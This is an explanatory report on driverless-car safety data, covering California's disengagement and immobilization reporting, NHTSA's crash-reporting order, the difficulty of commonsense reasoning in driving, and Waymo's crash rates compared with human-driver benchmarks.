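# Self-driving car failures after millions of miles: what disengagement and crash data show about common sense

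## How driverless cars work and what counts as an elementary error

A driverless car drives itself within set conditions, with nobody inside responsible for steering, braking or watching the road. The hardware and software that do the driving are together called an automated driving system (ADS). In the United States, most people encounter these cars as robotaxis, which they hail through an app. Waymo, the Alphabet company with the largest American fleet, reports more than 271 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, and far fewer injuries than human drivers would have caused over the same distance. Yet driverless cars have also pulled away past stopped school buses and driven between cones into closed lanes, and any judgment of a driving system from public data has to account for both the safety record and these errors.

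### Who runs driverless cars at the end of 2026

Waymo is well ahead of its American rivals. It opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, which brought it to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). By late October it was in 15 metropolitan areas (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). It then had roughly 4,000 cars, and it reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

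Tesla has run its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, in Austin since September and plans to start in Miami soon, according to a CNBC report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *马斯克警告Cybercab风险* (2026). Las Vegas has the most crowded market. Motional, which Hyundai controls, began driverless rides there through Uber on 2 December, a month after its competitor Zoox joined the app. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Motional goes fully driverless on Uber in Las Vegas* (2026) adds that Motional's fleet is starting small and does not yet serve the airport.

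Many more companies test self-driving cars than carry passengers in them. In California, 36 companies held permits in June 2026 to test with a human behind the wheel, and only six had received a permit to test without a driver, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

### Levels of automation, and why they produce different data

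*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering association SAE International, gives the usual classification of these systems, with six levels from 0 to 5. A level describes how the human and the machine divide the work, not how well the machine drives. Only levels 2, 3 and 4 matter here.

At level 2 the system steers and controls speed, while the driver watches the road and corrects the system's mistakes. BMW's Motorway Assistant, for example, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h but requires them to keep their eyes on the road. Tesla's FSD (Supervised), the driver-assistance product in its ordinary cars, is also level 2. The online gloss *Driving Automation Definitions* has a good rule of thumb for such products: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving."

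At level 3 the ADS does all the driving within its set conditions, and the person in the driver's seat may read email but must take over within seconds of an alert. BMW sold a level 3 system, Personal Pilot L3, for motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) reports that BMW planned to drop it in April 2026 and that Mercedes had shelved its own version, Drive Pilot. Both systems were expensive and worked in few situations. WardsAuto reports that Mercedes is developing a faster successor. For now, very little of the public record comes from level 3.

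A level 4 system doesn't need a person ready to take over. If a part fails, or if the car is about to leave the conditions its developer designed it for, the system must bring the car to a safe stop. Waymo's robotaxis work this way, so anyone on board is a passenger, even someone in the driver's seat.

This division of work limits what the data can show. When a level 2 system lets the car drift toward a barrier and the driver corrects it, the public record usually contains nothing. If the driver fails to correct it, the recorded crash reflects failures by both the system and the driver. A low crash rate at level 2 may therefore reflect a good system or attentive drivers. In a level 4 car, nobody on board will catch the mistake, so it results in a collision, a traffic violation or a car that will not move.

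SAE International assigns levels by what the developer designed the system to do, so a prototype robotaxi with a safety driver on board is still level 4. But its data resemble level 2 data, because a human is there to step in.

### One scene, from sensor to brake

Suppose a ball rolls into the street from between two parked vans as a driverless car approaches at 25 mph, or about 11 metres a second.

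The sensors detect the ball first. Cameras record its colour and shape. Lidar, which times the return of laser pulses, measures how far away it is, and radar measures its distance and speed, even in rain. (Tesla relies on cameras.) Perception software turns these measurements into a list of objects, each with a type, size, position and velocity. The software may list the ball as a ball, or only as a small unclassified object moving left at two metres a second.

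Prediction software then forecasts where each object will be over the next few seconds, often as several possible paths with a probability for each. It can easily forecast that the ball will cross the lane and reach the far kerb. Planning software scores possible paths for the car on collision risk, legality and comfort, and picks one. A controller converts that choice into steering and braking, and the cycle repeats many times a second.

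This account leaves out people the sensors have not yet detected. A human driver slows down for a ball because a child may run after it. Until the sensors detect the child, the child is not on the system's list of objects, so the prediction software has nothing to forecast. A system that works only from the list may correctly predict that the ball will be gone before the car arrives, and hold its speed. With half a second's delay and firm braking at 6 m/s², a car needs about 16 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 7 metres from 15 mph.

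Engineers can deal with the missing child by writing a rule that slows the car beside any gap large enough to hide a pedestrian. They can also train the planner to imitate human drivers, who slowed down in such scenes for reasons the recordings do not contain. Someone watching from the pavement would see the same cautious driving in either case.

Most of this chain now comes from training. For perception, a neural network learns to reproduce the labels on huge numbers of images and laser scans. Prediction networks learn from recordings of traffic, which need almost no separate labelling because they show where everybody went next. Planning varies more, and can use written rules, a network that imitates human driving or practises in simulation, or a network whose proposals must pass a written safety check. Control is mostly conventional engineering. A "learned driving system" is any system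 in which perception, prediction or planning comes from data instead of written rules.

In a modular system, engineers build the stages separately and specify what passes from one to the next. They can test each stage alone, and after a mistake they can check whether the ball was missing from the list or whether the planner failed to use it. However, information can be lost between stages. If perception passes on only "small object, moving left", no later stage can determine that the object was a toy. In an end-to-end system, developers train the whole chain together, from sensor data to the car's path, so any detail that improves the driving can reach the last step. The cause of a mistake is then harder to find, because there may be no readable list to inspect. Companies mix the two designs, for instance by training the stages jointly while keeping an object list that engineers can read.

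### Where the car may drive, and how it stops

Every level 4 car has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and hours in which it is approved to drive. The developer sets these limits, but a regulator may influence them. California makes manufacturers submit their domains, and since April 2026 its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has had the power to shrink a company's domain after a safety problem, according to the California State Assembly.

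Passengers notice the boundary mainly as an inconvenience. A Cybercab rider in Austin said that a 10-minute trip became a 70-minute detour because the car could not use highways (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour*). Companies widen their domains as they gain confidence. In October Waymo announced nearly 250 more square miles across five markets (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). SAE International points out that revenue and risk management can also set the limits, so a narrow domain does not prove that the technology is weak. But a safety record from city streets is little evidence of how safely a car would drive on motorways.

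Geographic limits are easy to enforce because a street is either inside the service area or outside it. Limits on weather and road conditions are harder to enforce. These conditions can change within minutes, and under SAE International's definitions the ADS itself must determine when they have changed enough to require a stop. A car approved for light rain must therefore recognize when the street ahead has flooded, which takes some understanding of the scene.

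Many driverless cars also carry a detailed map of the area where they operate, showing the position of lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights. The car finds its position by comparing what its sensors detect with the map, and it can follow a lane whose paint has worn away. The map helps less when the street has changed since the survey. If road workers close a lane with cones, the map still shows the lane, and the software has to give the cones priority.

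When a trip cannot safely continue, the car should reach a minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. The car can do this by pulling onto the shoulder, or by stopping in its lane if the failure allows nothing better. It can therefore block an ambulance while doing what its designers intended. California counts the stop as an immobilization if the car then cannot go on until a person retrieves or drives it.

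### Elementary errors and common sense

An elementary error is a driving mistake that one would expect an attentive licensed driver with the same view to avoid. Human crash statistics include drivers who are drunk or half asleep, so a fleet can injure fewer people than human drivers do and still make elementary errors. The condition about the view excludes cases that nobody could have handled, such as a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van an instant before impact. An error can be elementary even if it causes no crash, as when a car passes a stopped school bus on an empty street.

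An error can be elementary under this definition whatever its cause. In October 2021 a Pony.ai test car in California hit a road divider and a traffic sign, which an attentive driver would not do. The federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), found that the ADS had shut down less than 2.5 seconds before the impact. According to an account quoted by the California State Assembly, a diagnostic function could mistake a tiny rounding difference for an error in the car's position. A software bug caused this elementary error, and better knowledge of the everyday world would not have prevented it.

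Commonsense reasoning means using everyday knowledge of things, people and rules to understand an unfamiliar scene and act appropriately. *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (Davis and Marcus, 2015) is the standard explanation of why machines find this hard. It uses deliberately silly examples, such as whether sticking a pin into a carrot leaves a hole in the carrot or the pin, and whether a robot waiter should pour wine into a glass with a dead cockroach in it. Its assessment of 2015 technology is out of date, and a current language model answers both questions easily. Its analysis of the difficulty has held up better, and much of it applies to the ball in the street.

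Such reasoning is plausible but uncertain. The driver is right to slow down for a ball even though most balls have no child behind them. The reasoning also needs the right level of generality. A rule about balls will miss a runaway dog or a hat in the wind, while a rule about every moving object would make the car brake for leaves. Driving also has a long tail, meaning a great many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common. Davis and Marcus argue that with a long tail, progress is fast at first, because a few frequent cases make up most of the data, and then gets slower and slower.

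The everyday knowledge that driving requires is of at least three kinds, and a system may be good at one and poor at another.

- **Physical knowledge** concerns how things behave. Water has depth, so a smooth, shining stretch of road after a storm may be a metre deep.
- **Social knowledge** concerns what people mean and what they are likely to do. An officer's wave is an order, even against a red light, while the same gesture from a pedestrian is only a courtesy.
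- **Institutional knowledge** concerns what a society has agreed that things stand for. Cones close a lane, although nothing physical prevents a car from driving between them.

The kinds overlap, and drivers must obey the officer's wave only because an institution gives the officer authority. Davis and Marcus found that researchers had made real progress on narrow parts of physical reasoning but had done hardly any work on social institutions.

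### Who writes the mistakes down

Most of what outsiders can learn about these mistakes comes from five kinds of public record. California used to collect disengagement reports, which recorded when automated mode ended because the technology failed or the safety driver had to take over. In April 2026, the state replaced them with other records, including immobilization reports.

| Record | Who files it | What it leaves out |
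|---|---|---|
| Disengagement reports | Companies with a California testing permit, yearly to the DMV, under the former rule | Commercial service under a deployment permit; mistakes that the safety driver let pass |
| Crash reports | Companies that operate an ADS, to NHTSA, under a federal order called the Standing General Order | Mistakes without a crash; the miles needed to calculate a rate |
| Recall reports | The manufacturer, to NHTSA, after finding a safety defect | Faults that nobody has classed as a safety defect; most technical detail |
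| Accident investigations | Government investigators, chiefly the National Transportation Safety Board and NHTSA | All but a few selected cases; quick answers, since an inquiry can take a year or more |
| Immobilization reports | Companies with a California testing or deployment permit, to the DMV | Stops that end without a human driving or retrieving the car; stops in other states |

Counts from these records need careful interpretation. The crash reports include contacts too slight for any human driver to call the police. Waymo estimates that 41 percent of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. The records also miss some errors. If a car starts moving and passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, it prompts neither a crash report nor an immobilization report, and the public may learn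 of it only through the school district's bus cameras.

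## How to read disengagement reports

For years, the most quoted number about any self-driving car was the distance it covered between disengagements. California required companies to report disengagements from 2014 until April 2026. Claims Journal (2020) described the data as the only standardized measure of the technology available to the American public, although the companies that supplied it were already questioning its value. Reporters and campaigners used the data to rank companies, the purpose it suits least. The reports still matter because much research relies on them and because California wrote its new rules to replace them.

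### What companies had to report

*Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, applied to every company with a permit to test on public roads, with or without a safety driver. It counted a disengagement only when the technology failed or when safety required the test driver to take "immediate manual control". For a car with no driver, the safety condition was met when the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required someone to switch off automated mode. A safety driver taking the wheel at the end of a shift did not count as a disengagement.

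Each company sent the DMV a report by 1 January, covering the 12 months to the end of November. The form, California DMV's *Annual Report of Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement* (2021), had one row for each disengagement, with the date, the vehicle, the type of road and who had ended automated mode (the system, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger). The last box was for the facts that caused the disengagement, which the regulation required companies to describe in plain language and in enough detail for a non-technical person to understand. Companies also listed how many miles each vehicle had driven in automated mode each month.

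Companies did not have to report tests on private roads, in other states or in simulation, or tests of systems below level 3, such as Tesla's FSD (Supervised). The largest exemption was for cars under a deployment permit, which a company needs for commercial service, so mistakes a Waymo made while carrying a paying passenger in San Francisco did not appear in the report. According to the California State Assembly, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. Waymo's last annual report covers about 3.3 million miles.

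The exemption also distorted the state totals. Reported test miles fell from 9.1 million in 2023 to 4.5 million in 2024. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* says the likely reason is that Waymo moved more of its driving from testing to deployment. The total is a poor measure of the industry's activity, because it fell by about half just as the largest company was moving into commercial service.

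### The last annual figures

The California DMV released the final disengagement reports on 20 February 2026. According to its *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), companies drove more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025. The DMV also states that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, compared the companies anyway. It was arguing against a ballot measure by which Uber hopes to limit its liability, and its main target was Nuro, which supplies the driving technology for Uber's planned robotaxi. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* takes these figures from the DMV's data:

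| Company | Test miles, 2025 | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Nuro had averaged 2,044 miles per disengagement the year before, with 103 disengagements in 210,544 miles. Chance does not explain the fall. At its 2024 rate, Nuro would have had about 77 disengagements over its 2025 miles, but it had 244. The totals do not show what changed. The software may have got worse, or Nuro may have moved to harder streets or a new vehicle while it prepared the Uber service, or told its safety drivers to be stricter. Consumer Watchdog calls the results "unsuccessful", but that is only one possible reading.

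The order of the top two companies is just as hard to interpret. Zoox's figure is based on 20 disengagements, so its underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39,000 to 99,000 miles per disengagement (a 95 percent interval, if disengagements are independent). That whole range is above Waymo's figure, but few people who follow the industry would conclude that Zoox's cars drive three times as well as Waymo's. Waymo's history suggests why they shouldn't. Waymo drove 5,128 miles per disengagement in 2016, according to WonderHowTo's *2016 Disengagement Reports Show Waymo Absolutely Crushing the Competition*. The figure rose to 36,908 by 2021. In 2025 it was about half that, which was still higher than in 2024.

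Waymo's numbers were worse in 2025 than in 2021, although its system had carried passengers for more than 32 million miles in California in the meantime. A more likely explanation than a decline in the system is that once a company has a commercial service, it uses its test permit for whatever is new and difficult. The reports cannot confirm this, since they don't record why a company was testing.

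Some researchers still treat the disengagement rate as a measure of reliability. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls the DMV data one of the most reliable long-term public sources, and calculates that Waymo improved by about 19 percent a year up to 2023. It also converts one disengagement per 60,000 miles into one potential accident per 750,000 to 3 million miles. But there is no fixed ratio between disengagements and crashes, and Waymo's 2025 figure does not fit the trend.

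### Why miles per disengagement cannot rank companies

The rule counted a takeover when safety required it, but a study by the US Department of Transportation found that each company used its own definition of when that was. Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024) explain in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* that Waymo simulated what would have happened if the safety driver had not stepped in, and left out the cases where nothing bad would have followed. That is a defensible reading of the rule, but a company that reported every takeover would look far worse with an identical car.

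A German field test with complete records shows how much the definition of a disengagement can matter. Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026), in *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests*, drove a Volkswagen van with open-source driving software for 236 km over 26 rides. The safety driver or a remote operator took over 30 times, or once every 4.9 miles. The logs showed that six takeovers were unnecessary. In six others, the van had got stuck behind vehicles standing in its lane, which hardly called for immediate manual control. A company reading California's definition narrowly could leave out all 12 and report one disengagement every 8.1 miles from the same rides.

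Disengagement rates also depend on how readily safety drivers take over. Humans initiated 86 percent of the disengagements that California companies reported for 2022 and 2023, and Khan and colleagues note that many of these drivers had instructions to take over if they had any doubt. This instruction is sensible, but it raises the disengagement rate. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), which reviews earlier studies, reports that automatic disengagements became rarer with experience while the rate of manual ones stayed high. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that the rate may instead fall because drivers come to trust the car, even if the system has not changed.

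The choice of roads can change the number of miles per disengagement even if the car and the driver stay the same. Suppose a system disengages once every 500 miles in the city and once every 10,000 miles on freeways, and its developer tests it for 100,000 miles. If half of those miles are in the city, the system disengages 100 times there and 5 times on freeways, or about once every 950 miles overall. If only a tenth of the miles are in the city, it disengages 20 times there and 9 times on freeways, or about once every 3,450 miles.

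A rival's system could be twice as good on both kinds of road, with a disengagement every 1,000 miles in the city and every 20,000 on freeways. If the rival tested only in the city, it would score 1,000 and rank well below the worse system. Comparing only city driving would correct for this, but the reports lacked the necessary data. Companies gave the type of road for every disengagement, but only a monthly mileage total for each vehicle, not broken down by road type.

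Companies also wrote the reports themselves and had a reason to report few disengagements, because bad numbers made headlines. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) matched the disengagement reports for 2015 to 2019 with crash reports and found that some disengagements described in the crash reports were missing from the companies' annual lists. The lists were therefore incomplete even for events that ended in a collision, though this doesn't prove that anyone hid them, since a company may have decided that they did not meet the definition.

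Small samples produced some odd rankings as well. BMW came second in 2016 because it had driven 638 miles and disengaged once.

The companies complained about this every year. Fenwick's *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road* quotes the head of one San Francisco company, who called the reports "woefully inadequate". Such complaints are self-interested, but independent researchers largely agree. Skokan and Mareček's *Could Disengagement Reports Indicate Evolution of Autonomous Vehicles?* (2025) found that disengagements had declined while distances grew, which may indicate better technology, but that inconsistent reporting and different operational design domains limited direct comparison between companies.

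Miles per disengagement is more useful for following one company over several years, but only if the change is very large. Zoox drove 1,627 miles per disengagement in 2020, according to The Robot Report, and about 37 times as far in 2025. Easier routes and a narrower definition of disengagement could account for some of that increase, but probably not all of it, since Zoox now carries passengers without a driver. A doubling or halving is best treated as a reason to ask the company what it changed.

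### What the stated causes contain

The box for causes looks like the most valuable part of the form, and researchers have studied it for a decade. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016) sorted disengagements into system failures, infrastructure problems and external factors such as weather, mainly to study how quickly safety drivers reacted. Favarò, Eurich and Nader (2018) were already criticizing the inconsistent reporting. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (Zheng, Clark and colleagues, 2025) describes how Min and colleagues (2022) left causes aside and treated each disengagement as a system failure so that they could model how often failures recur.

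Other researchers classified the causes themselves. Khan and colleagues summarize a study by Boggs, Arvin and Khattak (2020) of reports from 2014 to 2018, and add their own classification of the reports for 2022 and 2023. *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance* (Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban, 2025) covers most of the years between. The German field test is much smaller, but its team could check each cause against the logs.

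| Study | Disengagements classified | Perception | Prediction | Planning | Hardware and software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boggs and colleagues | 5,731 | 21% | no separate class | 35% | 26% |
| Kohanpour and colleagues | about 39,000 | 10% | no separate class | 17% | 2% |
| Khan and colleagues | 14,778 | 17% | 24% | 21% | 17% |
| Seegert and colleagues | 30 | 40% | no separate class | 27% | 10% (hardware only) |

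The rows do not add up to 100 percent because they leave out some of each study's classes, such as control errors and other road users. The studies still disagree widely about hardware and software, which caused one in four disengagements in one study of California's data and one in 50 in another.

Much of the difference comes from which companies filed reports and how they worded them. Apple alone submitted 73 percent of the reports for 2022 and 49 percent of those for 2023. Motional attributed at least 90 percent of its disengagements to system faults in both years, while Waymo attributed about half to control and Zoox about half to prediction. Across all companies, the share that Khan and colleagues attributed to planning fell from 30 percent to 9 percent in one year. Driving software does not change that quickly across an industry, but Apple filed fewer reports, new companies began filing,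 and some companies changed the prompts their safety drivers used to write the descriptions.

Many descriptions give no cause. Companies reported 159,840 disengagements between 2014 and 2018, and Boggs and colleagues had to discard about 147,000 of them because they came from two companies that described every human takeover as "operator takeover". The same phrase is the largest class in the study by Kohanpour and colleagues, at 39 percent. In the 2022 and 2023 reports, Khan and colleagues found only 542 distinct descriptions for 14,778 disengagements, because most rows repeated a stock sentence.

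The description "operator takeover" is useless for studying common sense because it records only that a human acted, which the form already shows in another column. Fuller descriptions can still leave the cause unclear. Khan and colleagues found cases in which a car moved into a lane of stopped or slow traffic without slowing down, and others in which construction blocked the lane. In the first kind of case, the car may have failed to detect the traffic, misjudged its speed, or detected everything correctly and planned badly. Only the last of these could be a failure to understand the scene. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* points out more generally that a bad route plan may come from the planning software or from inaccurate sensor data, and that the DMV's data cannot settle which.

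The largest single cause in the 2022 and 2023 reports has the same problem. Khan and colleagues label it incorrect estimation of the behaviour or path of other road users, and it accounts for all of the 24 percent attributed to prediction. The label would cover both a car that fails to predict that a delivery driver is about to step into the road and a car whose tracker gets a cyclist's speed slightly wrong.

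The best hint about common sense in the California data comes from a study of more than 2,500 disengagements in the 2021 reports, which Khan and colleagues also summarize. It separated faults, where something broke or contained a bug, from insufficiencies, where the system worked as designed but was not good enough. Insufficiencies made up 69 percent of disengagements and faults 14 percent. Poor common sense would count as an insufficiency, but so would a camera that cannot cope with glare. Poor common sense therefore accounts for at most 69 percent of the disengagements, and probably far less.

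Complete logs can support a much more detailed analysis, as the German test shows. Eight of its 30 takeovers happened because the software lost track of an object that was still there. In one, it stopped detecting a bus directly in front, and the planner accelerated into the space that the bus occupied. A human driver would have known that the bus was still there. The software handled 312 of 316 traffic lights correctly, a success rate of 98.7 percent, but misreading the other four still led to four more takeovers in less than 150 miles.

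In the six most revealing cases, other vehicles stood in the van's lane. The van should wait behind them if they are stopped at a red light and go around them if they are parked, but the software could not reliably tell a queue from a row of parked cars. Human drivers combine clues such as brake lights, hazard lights, a courier's logo or people standing beside the vehicle without much thought. Seegert and colleagues consider it very complex to write rules for all these clues and suggest using models with broader semantic reasoning instead. On a California form, a company could have entered such a case as a planning discrepancy, or might have left it out because nobody was in danger.

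### What replaced the reports in April 2026

On 28 April 2026 California dropped disengagement reports and introduced several narrower records. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo to the industry, sets out who must file each one. (Crash reports also continue, in the federal format.)

| New record | Who files it, and how often | What it can catch that the old reports missed |
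|---|---|---|
| System failures | Testing with a safety driver, monthly; level 3 cars in deployment, quarterly | Failures in level 3 cars after customers have them |
| Immobilizations | Driverless testing, monthly; driverless deployment, quarterly | Robotaxis that get stuck in a traffic lane during commercial service |
| Hard braking | All testing, monthly | Sudden braking that involves no takeover |
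| Miles travelled | Testing, monthly; deployment, quarterly | The distance driven in commercial service, without which nobody can calculate a rate |
| Police notices of noncompliance | All permit holders, within 72 hours of receiving a notice | Traffic violations that involve neither a takeover nor a crash |

The biggest gain is that the reporting rules now cover commercial service. Until now, the DMV learned of immobilized robotaxis from social media and the news, according to the California State Assembly. Companies must now report how many minutes a car was stopped and what attempts were made to move it before a human drove it. They must also report whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, stood on rail tracks, or got stuck at the same time as other cars from the same company. A stop that affects many cars at once suggests a shared cause, such as a software fault or a situation that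 none of them could handle.

The record of system failures is narrower than the record it replaces. California defines a system failure as a malfunction, including degraded performance, that keeps the ADS from reliably doing its part of the driving. Companies testing with a safety driver must report each time the driver took over because of such a failure. This should exclude most of the takeovers by nervous drivers that made the old figures hard to interpret.

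The new rule may also remove some of the most informative events. Suppose a test car with no broken parts drives between cones into a closed lane, and the safety driver has to take over. The old rule covered that case because safety required the takeover. Under the new rule, the company has to decide whether misinterpreting cones is a malfunction. If companies decide it isn't, mistakes of this kind during supervised testing will mostly disappear from the public record. The 2021 reports suggest that many events could be lost this way, since insufficiencies outnumbered faults by about five to one.

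Hard braking has a numerical definition, which leaves less to a company's judgment. A test car must be on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 mph, and it must lose at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) while braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second. Losing 3 m/s takes 0.6 seconds at 5 m/s² and half a second at 6 m/s². Above 6 m/s², the half-second minimum becomes the stricter condition, so a car braking at 8 m/s² has to lose 4 m/s before the event counts. At the threshold, a car slows from 35 to about 28 mph within 9 metres, which passengers would notice.

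Such braking may be correct if a child has run into the road, or a mistake if the object was a plastic bag, so the report must name the type of object that the car perceived. Many entries for harmless objects would be evidence that a system cannot tell which objects matter. The old reports would have left out these events whenever the safety driver did not take over. Needless braking is also dangerous because the driver behind does not expect it. Federal regulators investigated Cruise, a robotaxi company that has since closed, after its cars braked inappropriately and other vehicles ran into them.

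The definition's speed threshold excludes 25 mph residential streets, where children are most likely to run after a ball. The braking record also covers only testing, so a company that moves its cars from a test permit to a deployment permit stops reporting hard braking, much as it once stopped reporting disengagements.

The police notices come closest to recording elementary errors. Since 1 July 2026, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice to the manufacturer, which must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer asks for a priority review. The notice confirms that the automated system was driving and names the alleged violation, the place and the time. The DMV may then request video. A car that drives past a stopped school bus on an empty street can now appear in the state's records even if it hits nothing, but only if an officer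 sees it. The number of notices will therefore depend partly on how many officers patrol the streets where the cars drive, and on how many of them choose to issue notices.

Companies had to begin monthly reporting on 26 August 2026 and file their first quarterly reports by 30 September. In early December it was still unclear whether the DMV had published any of these filings. Its memo sets filing deadlines but no date or format for publishing the data.

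## How to compare crash rates with human drivers

Crash rates can show whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers because police have recorded human crashes for decades, whereas human drivers have no disengagement rate to compare against. But robotaxi companies and human drivers report very different sets of crashes, and most of the work in a fair comparison is correcting for that difference.

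### What triggers a federal crash report

The robotaxi crash data come from reports required by the Standing General Order, which NHTSA issued in 2021 to learn quickly of possible safety defects. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires companies to report certain crashes on public roads if the automated driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so that they can't avoid reporting a crash because the system shut off at the last moment. A collision between other vehicles also counts if the car's braking or steering allegedly contributed to it, even if the car itself touched nothing.

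A company has five days to report a crash if somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle needed a tow, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Less serious crashes go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that amount, the company reports only crashes in which its own car hit another vehicle or no other vehicle was involved. For Level 2 systems such as Tesla's FSD (Supervised), a tow or property damage alone doesn't require a report, so their crash counts aren't comparable with those of robotaxis.

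Companies that report late or untruthfully risk fines of up to $27,874 a day for each violation. This gives them a strong incentive to comply but doesn't guarantee that they will. In 2024, for example, Cruise agreed to a consent order with NHTSA after failing to fully report a crash with a pedestrian.

The company also writes the narrative of what happened. It may ask NHTSA to keep that narrative confidential, along with the software version and whether the car was inside its operational design domain. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found redactions in nearly all the narratives from 2021 to 2024. Companies had blacked out some of them completely.

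Even a complete narrative can mislead. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to identify the striking vehicle from the narratives, based only on the geometry of the contact. In 26 crashes, the report's separate damage entries showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. The model's answer matched those entries in only seven of the crashes, and Jang attributes the mismatches to the companies' framing. The damage entries are therefore a better starting point for determining who hit whom.

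Before the amendment took effect on 16 June 2025, companies had to report any contact that caused damage, however slight. The $1,000 threshold removes many of these trivial reports, but it also makes reporting uneven. A company must report $500 of damage that its robotaxi does to another car, but may not have to report $500 of damage that another driver does to its waiting robotaxi. Waymo (2025) notes that no human data have this asymmetry, and it has stopped comparing minor crashes for that reason. The asymmetry should also raise the share of reported crashes in which a robotaxi was the striking vehicle after June 2025, even if the driving stays the same. Consumer Reports, the American consumer organization, criticized the amended order for dropping some reports and doing little about companies that underreport.

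Raw counts of reports are almost useless. Until the amendment, several companies often had to report the same crash, and each update added another record. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 records and found 977 separate incidents. They then removed those that happened off public roads, those in which a human was driving, and those that weren't real crashes, such as a parking-gate arm coming down on a car, which left 736.

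### How to build a human benchmark

A human benchmark is an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same miles in the same places. Waymo publishes the most detailed one. The company starts with police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where its robotaxis operate. It then keeps only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road the robotaxis use, and leaves out freeways.

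The next step is to count vehicles instead of crashes, because a robotaxi fleet's record counts each of its own vehicles that crashes. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That makes 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. If a fleet crashed as often as human drivers, comparing it with the 1.9 figure instead of the 3.3 would make it look almost 80 percent worse than them.

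Police records also miss many crashes. NHTSA estimates that about 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Since the records contain only 68 of every 100 injury crashes, the recorded rate has to be multiplied by about 1.47. Waymo makes this correction for injury crashes in general but not for serious injuries or airbag deployments, because there is no good estimate of how many of those are missing. Some probably are, so those two benchmarks may slightly understate how often human drivers have such crashes.

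Finally, the benchmark must reflect where the fleet drives. Suppose human drivers in a city have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a tenth of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.4. A robotaxi fleet that does half its driving downtown should be compared with a benchmark of 4. Waymo makes this adjustment using map cells of about half a square mile each. In data up to July 2024, the adjustment raised the benchmark by 18 percent for airbag crashes and 29 percent for injury crashes.

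Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day because the official mileage figures are annual averages. This probably makes the robotaxis look worse than they should. Teoh and colleagues found that 41 percent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent of human drivers' crashes, which suggests that the robotaxis do more of their driving at night.

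### Waymo's record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table shows crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
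| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

Without the correction for unreported crashes and the weighting by location, human drivers' injury crash rate would be about half as high, and Waymo's would be roughly two-thirds lower than theirs instead of 82 percent lower.

The serious-injury figure rests on only about 3 Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. A count of 3 could easily have been 1 or 6 by chance. The exact Poisson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, puts the fleet's true average over this distance between 0.6 and 8.8 crashes. If the true average were 8.8, the fleet would have 3 or fewer crashes only 2.5 percent of the time, and 3 or more would be equally rare if the average were 0.6. Dividing both limits by 58 gives a reduction of roughly 85 to 99 percent. This treats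 the benchmark of 58 as exact, but even if human drivers would have had only 29 such crashes, the upper limit of 8.8 would still be 70 percent lower.

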